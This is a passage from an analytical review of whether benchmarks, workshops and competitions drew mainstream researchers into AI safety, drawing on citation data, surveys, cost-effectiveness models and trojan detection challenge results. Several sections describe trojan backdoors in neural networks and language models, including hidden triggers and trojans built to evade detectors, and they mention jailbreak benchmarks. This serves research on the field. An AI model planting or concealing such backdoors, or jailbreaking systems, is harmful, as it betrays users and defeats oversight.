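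*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives a different impression, concluding that AI authors generally keep stable topics from one period to the next. It measures change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the mix of topics in an author's papers in two periods. The value is zero if the mixes are identical, and it rises as they overlap less:

JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

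P and Q are the two mixes, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a mix is. The median author in each of the five subfields scored between 0.25 and 0.30.

Suppose an author writes 80% of her papers on calibration and 20% on robustness, then reverses the proportions. Each mix has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and their average, an even split, has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.28. If the researchers measured in bits, a typical author changed emphasis about as much as this one, which seems like a lot of change to call "stable". Some of the change will be noise, because an author with few papers in each period will show a different mix by chance.

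A single score of this kind would be similar whether the author switched from calibration to robustness or to something unrelated. It therefore cannot distinguish a real move from a shift between neighbouring topics, which is what relabeling would mostly look like.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) covers more than 7 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, by 5.3 million authors. Its analysis of topic shifts includes only the 3.7 million authors with at least two papers, since nobody can change topic with only one. In a study of safety research, the same rule would exclude every student whose only paper so far is on a safety benchmark. A manual check of 100 names found that 96 were matched to the right papers. A 4% error rate matters if real moves are rare, because two people with the same name can look like one person who changed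 subject.

*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting someone as a new entrant to NLP only if they have at least three first-author papers on the subject, the first of them between 2019 and 2024. By this definition, 3,568 people qualify. Very few of the safety authors in Roytburg and Miller's data would probably meet a similar standard, so the number of people who "entered" safety could differ several-fold between two reasonable definitions.

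That study concerns researchers who move between conferences, and such moves could also distort a count of safety papers. A language researcher who used to publish at NLP conferences and now submits to ICLR will look new in the 2026 conference count. These moves probably did not drive the overall trend, because *Whose Safety?* also covered three NLP conferences and found a similar rise.

### Who builds the datasets

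The record for language models looks less orderly than the attraction account, in which people worried about safety build benchmarks and mainstream researchers then compete on them. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. In 69 cases (48%), all the authors came from universities or non-profit organisations. In 30 (21%), all came from industry, and the other 45 had authors from both.

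Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI each had an author on 15 of the datasets, and the University of California, Berkeley had one on 14. Among companies, Meta had the most with 13, ahead of Anthropic with 9. Most of these are large, general AI research institutions, so mainstream researchers seem to have built many of the datasets themselves. This weakens the idea that safety specialists had to supply the problems. However, affiliations don't show people's motives, and Berkeley and Stanford also employ people who have worked on safety for years.

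Dataset authors had 156 different affiliations, 101 of which appear on only one dataset. Röttger and colleagues used a broad definition of safety that includes social bias. Bias was the main focus of 14 of the 25 datasets published between 2018 and 2021, so many of the early builders came from a research tradition that the narrow counts would class as ethics.

Just over half of the datasets (75 of 144) had at least one company author, which fits the view that firms needed safety research for their products. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found a similar tilt among papers. They collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The companies produced 383 of them (33%), but only about 26% of the papers on generative AI as a whole. These eleven institutions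 are among the most prominent in the field, so the comparison leaves out the smaller universities where many newcomers may work.

### What researchers say about safety

Interviews and surveys could show why people chose a safety topic, but the available ones cover mostly beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, is a survey of 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research, their views on safety concerns and the arguments that change their minds. It was not designed to show how they chose their research problems.

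The most useful evidence on motives comes from interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Of the 97, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. The interviewer asked 55 of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 (24%) were potentially interested. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because the interviewer tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments for alignment research. If everyone who wasn't asked was uninterested, the share is 13% of all 97.

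Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others who were not interested said they would first need to see examples of the risks in current systems. Many of the potentially interested researchers wanted concrete technical problems that suited their skills. A benchmark provides such a problem, so these answers are the closest thing to direct support for Hendrycks and Woodside's account of what mainstream researchers want. But they show only what people said they would need, and nobody checked whether those who later received such a problem worked on it.

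A smaller pilot points the same way. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021. The participants preferred technical readings written for a machine learning audience to more philosophical ones. The sample was small, and liking a technical reading doesn't mean a researcher will change topic.

Early-career researchers may be easier to recruit. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, a reanalysis of earlier survey data, found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. If that sympathy affects what they work on, first-time authors should make up a large share of the newcomers, and their backgrounds are the hardest to judge from earlier publications.

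Approval of safety research was common before most of the growth in papers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents thought safety research should have higher priority than it did, only slightly more than in 2022. The survey's definition of safety research included work on making models easier to interpret and more robust, so respondents could support it without worrying about catastrophe. Since approval hardly changed, a change in attitudes is unlikely to explain the surge in papers. Opportunities to work on safety probably changed more, whether through benchmarks, jobs, grants or language models that anyone could test.

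The 97 interviews also suggest that arguments about advanced AI can persuade people without a benchmark. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The participants reported these effects themselves, and "something new" could range from reading a paper to starting a project.

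## Citations: who used the benchmarks, and for what

Citations are a poor guide to whether mainstream researchers took up the concrete problems that safety benchmarks offered. A paper that competes on a benchmark normally cites the paper that introduced it, but papers also cite benchmarks for reasons that have little to do with working on the problem.

### What a citation can mean

Under the iron rule that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, anyone who proposes a new OOD detector has to report the softmax baseline's score next to their own and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel. Such a citation usually means that the citing researchers spent months on the problem.

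Other researchers need a test but have no interest in the problem behind it. For some years people tried out new techniques on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and probably few of them cared much about reading digits. Someone with a new way of training image classifiers can likewise use ImageNet-C as one test among several, without studying robustness itself.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. The search returned about 37,100 papers, most of which mentioned the word in the abstract only as background. Citations of benchmarks probably include many passing mentions too, since adding a citation to an introduction takes a few seconds.

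The table shows four ways in which a paper might cite TruthfulQA.

| What the citing paper does | Work on truthfulness | Evidence of entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a way to make answers more truthful and tests it on TruthfulQA | Months | Yes, if the researchers had worked on something else before |
| Lists TruthfulQA among twenty scores for a new language model | Hours | No |
| Checks that a method for shrinking models does not hurt their answers | Days | No |
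| Says in its introduction that models repeat falsehoods | None | No |

A citation total counts every citing paper, whatever its reason for citing the benchmark. Suppose one benchmark has 3,000 citations, 5% of them from papers that try to solve its problem, and another has 600, 40% of them from such papers. The first has five times as many citations, but fewer papers that try to solve its problem (150 against 240).

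Citation totals can also miss researchers whom a benchmark influenced. A student who starts on OOD detection in 2023 may compare a new method only with recent detectors, without citing the 2016 baseline that began the competition among methods.

Few sources give dated citation counts for individual benchmarks. Toner and Acharya reported in February 2022 that Goodfellow and colleagues' 2015 paper had at least 6,000 citations, or roughly 850 a year. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* lists more than 2,600 by April 2026 for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots that appeared in 2023. That is about 950 a year for a paper that has never passed peer review. The two rates are close, but machine learning grew so much between the two periods that AdvBench's rate represents a smaller share of the field's attention.

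AdvBench also shows how hard citation counts are to interpret. Its paper also introduced a widely used jailbreaking method, so some of the 2,600 citations are for the attack, not the benchmark. According to *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, nearly 50,000 papers on language model safety appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Even if every paper that cites AdvBench were among them, they would make up about 5%. The 50,000 figure may well be too high, because the search for hallucination returned many irrelevant papers.

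A fair study would compare the yearly citations of the softmax baseline, ImageNet-C and TruthfulQA with those of general benchmarks from the same years, and sort the citing papers by what they did. No known study has done this. The remaining evidence is indirect. It covers which papers cite each other, how citations are distributed, and what it takes to score higher.

### Citation clusters and *Concrete Problems*

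Toner and Acharya used clusters of papers that CSET had built from citations alone. This kind of clustering generally links two papers when one cites the other. A program then sorts the papers into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. The program has no information about subjects, so a person then has to read titles and abstracts to learn what each group is about.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in the cluster about the future of AI, separate from the papers on adversarial examples. After Kurzweil's book and *Concrete Problems*, the most cited works in that cluster were the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Toner and Acharya judged about 41% of the cluster relevant to AI safety, compared with 96% of the main cluster on adversarial examples.

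If many robustness researchers had cited *Concrete Problems*, those citations would have pulled it towards their cluster. It sits apart from that cluster, which suggests that these researchers weren't following the safety agenda, as the relabeling explanation predicts.

It does not prove this, partly because each paper goes into only one cluster. If a paper had 55 citation links to works about the future of AI and 45 to robustness research, the program would probably put it with the first group, and the clusters would not show its links to robustness. A more direct test would be to count the papers in the adversarial cluster that cite *Concrete Problems*, but Toner and Acharya do not report that number.

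The subject matter could also explain the separation. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents and treats attackers as a related topic, so someone designing attacks on image classifiers had little reason to cite it. OOD detection would be a better test, because the softmax baseline paper cites *Concrete Problems* and takes up one of its five problems. However, Toner and Acharya's search terms probably missed most of the research on OOD detection.

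A work's place in a cluster also doesn't show why people cited it. Toner and Acharya think that many papers cite *Mind Children* for Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract thought is easier for computers than walking or seeing. Those papers tie the book to the futures cluster whether or not they discuss the future. A paper about adversarial examples may also be heavily influenced by the safety community without citing it, because its writers learned about the problem from a colleague or a blog post.

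The opposite mistake is possible for reward learning, which Toner and Acharya counted as a safety topic because it helps people specify what they want from an AI system. They knew of some researchers who worked on it for that reason, but much of the research in those clusters seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users. Counting citations inside the clusters would classify both kinds of work as safety research.

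The clusters also change. CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters but before they published, and the original clusters no longer exist in the same form. Toner and Acharya give the closest match for each one. It would be worth checking where *Concrete Problems* went in the new map, since a result that depended on one run of the clustering program would be weak evidence.

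### Citations per safety article

The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, in data through 2023. Duan's argument about careers requires that safety was a reasonable choice for a researcher who wanted citations, and this is some evidence that it was. It is not evidence that benchmarks, or anything else, brought people into the field.

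A few papers can dominate an average. If 1,000 articles have 16 citations each, adding one article with 12,000 raises the average from 16 to 28, though the typical article still has 16. ETO does not give the median, which would show whether most safety articles are cited more or only the famous ones are.

The comparison may also reflect who writes safety articles. The three largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose AI papers tend to be highly cited whatever the subject. The average for AI as a whole includes many articles from less prominent institutions. A fairer comparison would match each safety article with an article on another AI topic from the same institution and year.

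Growth in a field can raise the average citation count too, whatever caused the growth. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in one year and 300 in the next, and each of the later papers cites ten of the earlier ones. The earlier papers then get an average of 30 citations each, compared with ten if the field had stayed at 100 papers. This kind of rise results from people joining the field, so it isn't evidence of why they joined.

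ETO also looked at the most-cited tenth of safety articles from each year. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 18% of these, compared with 12% of all safety articles. For American organisations the figures were 44% and 30%, and for European ones 17% and 18%. Chinese safety articles therefore seem to have attracted citations about as readily as American ones. However, some articles lack information about where their authors work. This is probably more common among rarely cited articles, which would exaggerate both countries' advantage.

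### Most benchmarks get little use

Researchers use a small number of benchmarks heavily and most others hardly at all. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used records from Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. Among language datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. For computer vision, the figure was 21%. When the study included datasets from every year, the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision matched all the rest. These records are better evidence of use than citations, because they count papers that report a result.

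The pattern is more extreme in a small area of machine learning, research on class imbalance, where one category is much rarer than another, as fraud is among card payments. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews this research and counts 775 datasets, of which 552 (71%) appeared in a single paper and only 33 (4%) in ten or more. The same dataset often appears under several names or in several versions. The 775 came from 866 distinct names, and the total falls to 491 if versions derived from the same source count as one.

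The popular datasets in that field are also small. Half of those with a stated size have 800 examples or fewer. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's advice that a benchmark should be cheap and easy to use, although researchers may also keep using old, small datasets so that they can compare their scores with those in earlier papers.

Against this background, the fact that *AISafetyBenchExplorer* rates only 4% of its safety benchmarks "Popular" is not evidence that safety benchmarks do worse than others. A benchmark qualifies if it is clearly a community standard or has a strong citation record, so the rating is not a count of the papers that use it.

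*Benchmark of Benchmarks* examined what the more successful safety benchmarks have in common, using 31 papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. It measured adoption mainly by citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Adoption was most strongly associated with the fame of a paper's most prominent author. That author's h-index (the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each) had a rank correlation of 0.71 with citations per day, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

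Two testers spent up to four hours on each benchmark and found that the code for 39% ran without changes. Papers with ready-to-run code also had significantly more citations per day than papers with no accessible code, while papers whose code needed repairs did not. Tidy code made no detectable difference. These results give some support to Hendrycks and Woodside's advice about good software, but that advice leaves out the author's reputation, which seems to matter at least as much.

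Chu and colleagues, who did the study, warn that famous researchers may get more attention for the same work or may do better work. Either way, the result complicates the claim that benchmarks drew researchers to safety. If people cite a benchmark largely because they follow its author, some of them might have followed that author to a safety problem that had no benchmark.

The study also compared the 31 benchmark papers with 382 other papers on the same topics. It used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random benchmark paper scores higher than a random paper from the other group, minus the chance that it scores lower. For citations per day, Cliff's delta was 0.11 (roughly a 56% chance against 44%), which was not statistically significant. For GitHub stars, it was 0.30 (about 65% against 35%), which was significant.

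So a benchmark paper on jailbreaks did about as well academically as a paper that proposed an attack or a defence. Chu and colleagues read the citation result as a truly small effect, but their range of uncertainty runs from a slight disadvantage for benchmarks (0.09) to an advantage as large as the one in GitHub stars (0.31). Both groups also came from reading lists of visible papers, and all three topics had benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show how many people would have worked on jailbreaks without shared benchmarks.

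Scores that different papers report on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* points out that this can happen when teams repair broken code in different ways. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* found that the same score name can refer to different measures. "Attack success rate" can mean the share of jailbreak attempts that worked, the share after removing repeated strategies, or a grade for how harmful the answers were. Where scores are not comparable, the incentive that Hendrycks and Woodside had in mind is weaker, because nobody can be sure who is ahead.

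### Whether the users formed a community

*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers build and use datasets, describes benchmarks as having "a critical role in orienting the goals of machine learning communities". It also reports criticism that the focus on scores comes at the expense of careful experiments. The claim about goals supports the premise of the attraction account, but it is about the field in general. The survey does not trace where the people involved with any particular benchmark came from.

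*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review, gives a hint about whether the early and later safety benchmarks share a community. It sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they test and found that 170 (81%) test risks that people already know about and monitor, such as toxic text and fixed sets of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new examples of familiar risks. Only five test for problems that other machine learning researchers understand well but safety evaluations usually neglect, such as distribution shift and OOD detection.

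OOD detection was one of the first safety problems to get a widely used baseline, but ten years later it hardly appears among the safety benchmarks that the reviewers recognised. This suggests that most of the people who competed to beat the softmax baseline did not carry the problem into the newer research on language models. If they had joined a safety community, their subject would probably appear more often in its benchmarks.

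The reviewers' search method weakens this inference. They searched for papers with the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "alignment" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. The title and abstract of Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper contain none of these words, so the search would have missed the softmax baseline. It would also often miss later papers on OOD detection that describe their subject as reliability. The reviewers also ask readers to treat their counts as indicative.

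Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related safety problems. If so, some of the people citing the adversarial papers would otherwise have studied, for example, how fog affects image classifiers, and the citations overstate how many people safety research gained.

### When a better score needs no safety work

Companies that release a language model usually publish its scores on many benchmarks, often including some on safety. Whether the safety scores reflect any work on safety depends on what raises them. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) helps to answer this by measuring how safety benchmark scores correlate with general capability.

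| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Whether a chat model picks the truth over a common falsehood | 81.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and other deliberate changes | 65.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
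| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Photographs that an attacker has altered slightly | −41.8% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Whether a chat model resists prompts meant to get around its rules | −28.4% to −42.8% |

For the two image tests, the measure of capability is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For comparison, Ren and colleagues mention that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA correlates with general ability about as closely as those two sections correlate with each other. A company can therefore announce a higher score on TruthfulQA and cite Lin and colleagues without anyone having worked on truthfulness.

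The negative figures mean that the more capable models did worse. Greater capability alone is unlikely to improve a model's resistance to jailbreaks or gradient attacks, so a paper that reports such an improvement probably involved deliberate work on robustness. But the researchers may have come from the older literature on attacks. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

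The choice of score can matter more than the topic. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often, whereas root mean square calibration error measures only the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A list of papers that report "better calibration" would therefore mix papers that studied confidence with papers that trained a more accurate model.

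Ren and colleagues write that early research on image corruption proposed scores that controlled for capability and that later work moved away from them, though ImageNet-C was not among the main tests in the 2024 study. Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper includes such a score, which subtracts each network's error rate on clean photographs from its error rate on corrupted ones before comparing the network with AlexNet. Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of clean photographs and 80% of foggy ones wrong, and a newer network gets 24% and 60% wrong. The newer network's ordinary score is 60/80, or 75%, which looks like progress on fog. Its relative score is 36/36, or 100%, because fog raises both networks' error rates by 36 percentage points.

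A researcher who cites ImageNet-C and reports only the ordinary score can show progress on robustness just by using a better classifier. Its wide use is therefore weaker evidence of robustness work than it would be if everyone reported the relative score.

Ren and colleagues did not test OOD detection, but they note that researchers in that area commonly hold the model constant and change only the detection method. This makes it harder to improve on an OOD benchmark just by using a better classifier, so citations from papers that report such improvements should be fairly good evidence of work on detection. The citations don't show whether the researchers connected that work with safety.

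BBQ, a test for social bias, has one part in which the answer is clear from the text. Its designers included that part as an ordinary reading test for comparison, and scores on that part have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers nevertheless often report these scores as a measure of safety.

These correlations date from 2024 and come from models that are now old, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. No known test has repeated them on current models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* repeats the worry that safety scores may mostly reflect capability, but its evidence comes from reading and classifying benchmarks. A new test could well give different correlations, since the relationship between TruthfulQA scores and model size reversed between 2021 and 2024. Ren and colleagues likewise think that ANLI and ImageNet-A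 may once have measured something separate from general ability. A higher TruthfulQA score reported in 2021 is therefore better evidence of work on truthfulness than one reported in 2024.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, may be the clearest case of a benchmark that was widely used without drawing researchers to the problem it was built for. Its creators hoped it would allow realistic experiments on scalable oversight. Companies now routinely quote GPQA scores as a sign of scientific ability, and its correlation with capability was 77.7%. In 2024 Ren and colleagues wrote that scalable oversight had caught on among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, but had drawn limited interest elsewhere. They gave no figures, and GPQA was then less than a year old.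 Interest has probably grown since then, along with the rest of safety research. Even so, anyone who judged interest in scalable oversight by GPQA's citations would greatly overestimate it.

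## Workshops and competitions: attendance and what followed

Events offer a more direct view of newcomers than citations do, because organisers can see who came and ask them later what they are working on. The best-documented examples are three events at NeurIPS 2022: a social gathering, the ML Safety Workshop and the Trojan Detection Challenge competition. Only the competition had a score to beat. The Center for AI Safety published estimates of how many people took part, but nobody seems to have checked what they did afterwards.

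### Costs and attendance

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares the three events, using models built for the Center. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. An hour on a topic rated 10 for relevance counts ten times as much as an hour on adversarial robustness. The Center assigned these ratings using its own judgement.

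| Event | Cost | Participants implied | Estimated benefit (QARYs) | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | About 350 | 150 | 29,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | About 550 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | About 215 | 26 | 390 |

The participant numbers are each event's cost divided by the analysts' approximate cost per person ($15, $200 and $300), so they are very rough. A forum reader who ran the published code got averages of about 310, 590 and 210.

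These figures are estimates, not headcounts. The analysts modelled the events as if they had not yet happened, but used the real events to choose their numbers. For the social, they made a very rough estimate of how many people stayed longer than five minutes. For the online workshop, they estimated how many people followed at least one complete presentation, and counted paper submitters separately.

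Many of these attendees probably weren't new to safety. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) invited people "interested in or working on AI safety topics" to meet their peers. People already working on safety had more reason to accept than people who had never thought about it.

### The assumed effect of the competition

In a trojan attack, an attacker plants hidden behaviour in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Entrants in the challenge had to find such networks and work out what the attacker had done to them.

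The analysts assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already doing relevant trojan research, which the Center rated 10. They put the other half on topics rated 0.1. The average relevance of the entrants' research before the challenge was therefore

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

While they competed, all of them worked on trojans, so the average was 10. The analysts assumed that 2% of the competitors' research shifted towards trojans afterwards and that the average settled at 5.15. They also assumed that engineers who entered did not change what they worked on.

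The calculation is correct only if the 2% applies to the half who were not already studying trojans. Moving 2% of that half shifts 1% of all the research, which gives an average of 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1, or about 5.15. If 2% of all the research had moved, the average would have been about 5.25 and the lasting gain twice as large. So if 100 of the entrants were scientists, professors or doctoral students, the challenge's lasting effect under the model is equivalent to one person changing topic permanently.

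The figure of one person is an assumption the analysts put into the model. They asked people who had worked on the events what participants had been researching and how the event might have changed it, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They also described the model's assumptions as "first-pass guesses", mostly second-hand and made after brief thought.

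They recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after an event with those of a control group, because some researchers change topics anyway. If 5 of 50 entrants from other fields published on trojans within two years, that would not be evidence of successful recruitment if 5 of 50 similar researchers who never entered did the same.

The relevance ratings affect the final figure at least as much as the assumed shift does. The analysts began with a simple version in which every participant had a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness for the rest of their career, and otherwise did nothing relevant to safety. That gave the challenge 120 QARYs. Adjusting for who entered cut this to 45, because many were engineers, whose work counted a tenth as much as a scientist's. Adding the relevance ratings raised it to 360. The analysts then allowed for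 changing productivity and for people leaving AI, and valued each year's research 20% less than the previous year's, which reduced the figure to 26.

The analysts acknowledged that two plausible views about which topics matter could lead to final estimates more than a thousand times apart. One of their hypothetical events, a $50,000 prize on power aversion (getting AI systems not to seek power), shows how much the ratings matter. They kept the 2% shift, raised the topic's rating from 10 to 100, and got 490 QARYs, about 19 times the challenge's total. But there is little reason to expect researchers to move as readily to power aversion as to trojans, which already had a substantial literature and a government competition.

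By the Center's own figures, the challenge, the only event built around scores, did worst. The social cost less than a tenth as much and produced almost six times the benefit. The difference comes mostly from the analysts' assumptions about who attended. They counted a professor as ten scientists and expected the challenge to attract a much larger share of engineers. If they were right about the mix, competitions may be better at attracting people who like solving technical problems than people who decide what a research group works on.

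### Doubts about the social and the workshop

The forum reader who ran the code also asked about the social, which in the model raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.2574. The reader found this 25% increase surprising for a single evening and traced it to one line, (0.2 × 3 + (2/10) × 100). The line comes to 20.6, which the model divides by 400 attendees. The reader took this to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2, and asked where the number came from.

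Another reading seems more natural, because the model elsewhere gives the most relevant topics a rating of 100. On that reading, nearly all the gain comes from the equivalent of a fifth of one person moving to such a topic. The estimate would then be less extreme but very fragile, since the social's result would depend on whether one attendee in several hundred changed direction.

The reader also noticed that the model's average attendance was about 312, but the calculation divided by 400. Dividing by 312 would raise the average gain per attendee by about 28%, so if using 400 was a mistake, it made the social look less effective.

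One of the analysts explained the workshop's numbers in a reply on another forum. About 107 papers had come in from separate sets of authors. The people consulted thought that, without the workshop, about 3% of these papers would have been on topics rated 100, 30% on topics rated 10, 30% on topics rated 1, and most of the rest on topics rated 0.1. The analyst gave the average as 3.41, but these shares give more than 6, so the reply must contain an error or leave out a step.

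The same reply shows most clearly how little the organisers expected the workshop to change. The people consulted expected it to produce about six papers, roughly two of which would not have existed otherwise. They also thought that about a third of the submissions would have been on topics rated 10 or more anyway. A second forum reader doubted even this modest estimate, saying they did not have a strong sense of where the numbers came from.

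The workshop's prizes may even have encouraged relabeling. Awards made up $100,000 of its $110,000 budget, and the Center gave them to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their paper's appendix, which they could do after finishing the research. The analysts thought the exercise could plausibly nudge authors' later research slightly towards safety, but they did not expect the workshop papers to be much more relevant than what the authors would have written otherwise.

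### Who entered the Trojan Detection Challenge

What entrants did during the challenge is better documented. The organisers offered $50,000 in prizes, and first-place teams could co-author a paper on the results and speak at NeurIPS (Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022). *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined, but almost two thirds of them never submitted anything. The other 70 made 1,210 submissions, an average of about 17 each, which suggests that many of them worked at it for some time.

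Other counts differ. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), a listing on the platform that hosted the competition, shows 175 participants in detection, the main 2022 track, and between 53 and 72 in each of the other three. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, count only 18 teams in detection, perhaps because they used the final rankings rather than the number of sign-ups.

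For the detection track, Mazeika and colleagues trained 3,000 networks and planted trojans in half of them. Entrants had to identify the infected networks. In other tracks, they had to name the answer the attacker wanted, locate the trigger, or plant trojans that existing detectors would miss. In the final round, they had to detect trojans made with one of the best methods from the planting track.

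| Track | Score | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC, higher is better | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Attacker's chosen answer | Accuracy, higher is better | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Trigger location | Overlap with the true location, higher is better | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Hard-to-detect trojans | Detectors' AUROC, lower is better | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Final round | AUROC, higher is better | 60.3 | 100 |

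These gains are much larger than the few points by which early papers beat the softmax baseline, and entrants made them in about three and a half months. They are good evidence for one part of the attraction account, that a score and a prize can get people to work hard on a safety problem for a short time.

Some entrants were clearly not new to the problem. The PurdueRutgers team, which came second in two tracks, combined two trojan detectors that researchers at those universities had already published. Other entrants may have been newcomers. The team from Exness, an online broker, won the detection track by computing simple statistics on the weights in each layer of a network and training a simple model on them, which required little knowledge of earlier trojan research. But the win does not show that they were mainstream machine learning researchers or that they stayed with the subject.

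The track for hard-to-detect trojans also shows how people can pursue a score without addressing the concern behind it. A well-hidden trojan should push detectors to an AUROC of 50%, the level of guessing, and no lower. For two of their three detectors, the organisers rewarded lower scores without limit, which gave entrants a reason to go below 50%. A detector that scores 20% is still informative, because reversing its verdicts gives 80%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and found that the winning methods still beat the baseline after allowing for it.

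Trojans were also an established research subject by 2022. Researchers had demonstrated trojan attacks by 2017, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had run a detection competition, TrojAI, since 2019. The analysts' guess that half the relevant entrants already worked on trojans is therefore reasonable, and the challenge is a poor test of whether a benchmark can create interest in a problem that few people study.

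### Later competitions

The organisers ran a second edition in 2023, this time on language models. CodaLab lists 188 participants in its most popular trojan track, compared with 175 in the detection track the year before. Participation barely grew in a year when the number of safety papers at the three large conferences doubled, so the competition is unlikely to have been a main route into safety research.

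The 2023 trojan task was hard to make progress on. Entrants received a language model and a list of malicious outputs, and had to recover the secret phrases that triggered them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one entrant's results, in which the best run found a phrase that produced the given output about 99% of the time. Recovering the true phrase was harder. On a recall score of similarity to the real triggers, random sentences got 0.14, the three baseline methods got between 0.105 and 0.131, and the best run got 0.167.

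Detection was practically solved in 2022, and in 2023 entrants barely beat chance after months of effort, so neither result leaves later researchers much to do with the same data. The 2022 trigger-location track came closest to the low but improvable scores that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend, with a best score of 28.4 against a baseline of 6.6. However, Kotowski and colleagues report that only five teams entered the analysis task, which included that track. They suspect that detection drew more teams because it was simpler or because more existing methods applied to it.

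The entrant who reported the 2023 results was still writing about the robustness of language models three years later, the kind of persistence Hendrycks and Woodside hoped for. But this is a single case, and the person may have entered because of an existing interest in robustness.

Kotowski and colleagues list other trojan competitions, including TrojAI, which drew at most 31 teams in any of its 27 tasks, and a 2023 contest on repairing infected image classifiers, which drew 44. Their own competition, run for the European Space Agency in 2025, drew 217 teams. Entrants had to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 models that forecast spacecraft readings. The prizes totaled $1,000, a fiftieth of the 2022 challenge's pool. The competition ran on Kaggle, which has a large community of people who enter data science contests, and this probably explains the turnout better than any interest in trojans.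 Turnout may depend more on where a competition is held than on interest in its subject.

The space agency's contest was a partial successor to the Trojan Detection Challenge, since Kotowski and colleagues name the 2023 edition as the only earlier competition with a similar task. However, the problem came from a security project that the agency had funded, and their baseline adapted a 2019 detector. They might well have run the same contest even if the Trojan Detection Challenge had never existed.

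### Other workshops, and what happened to participants

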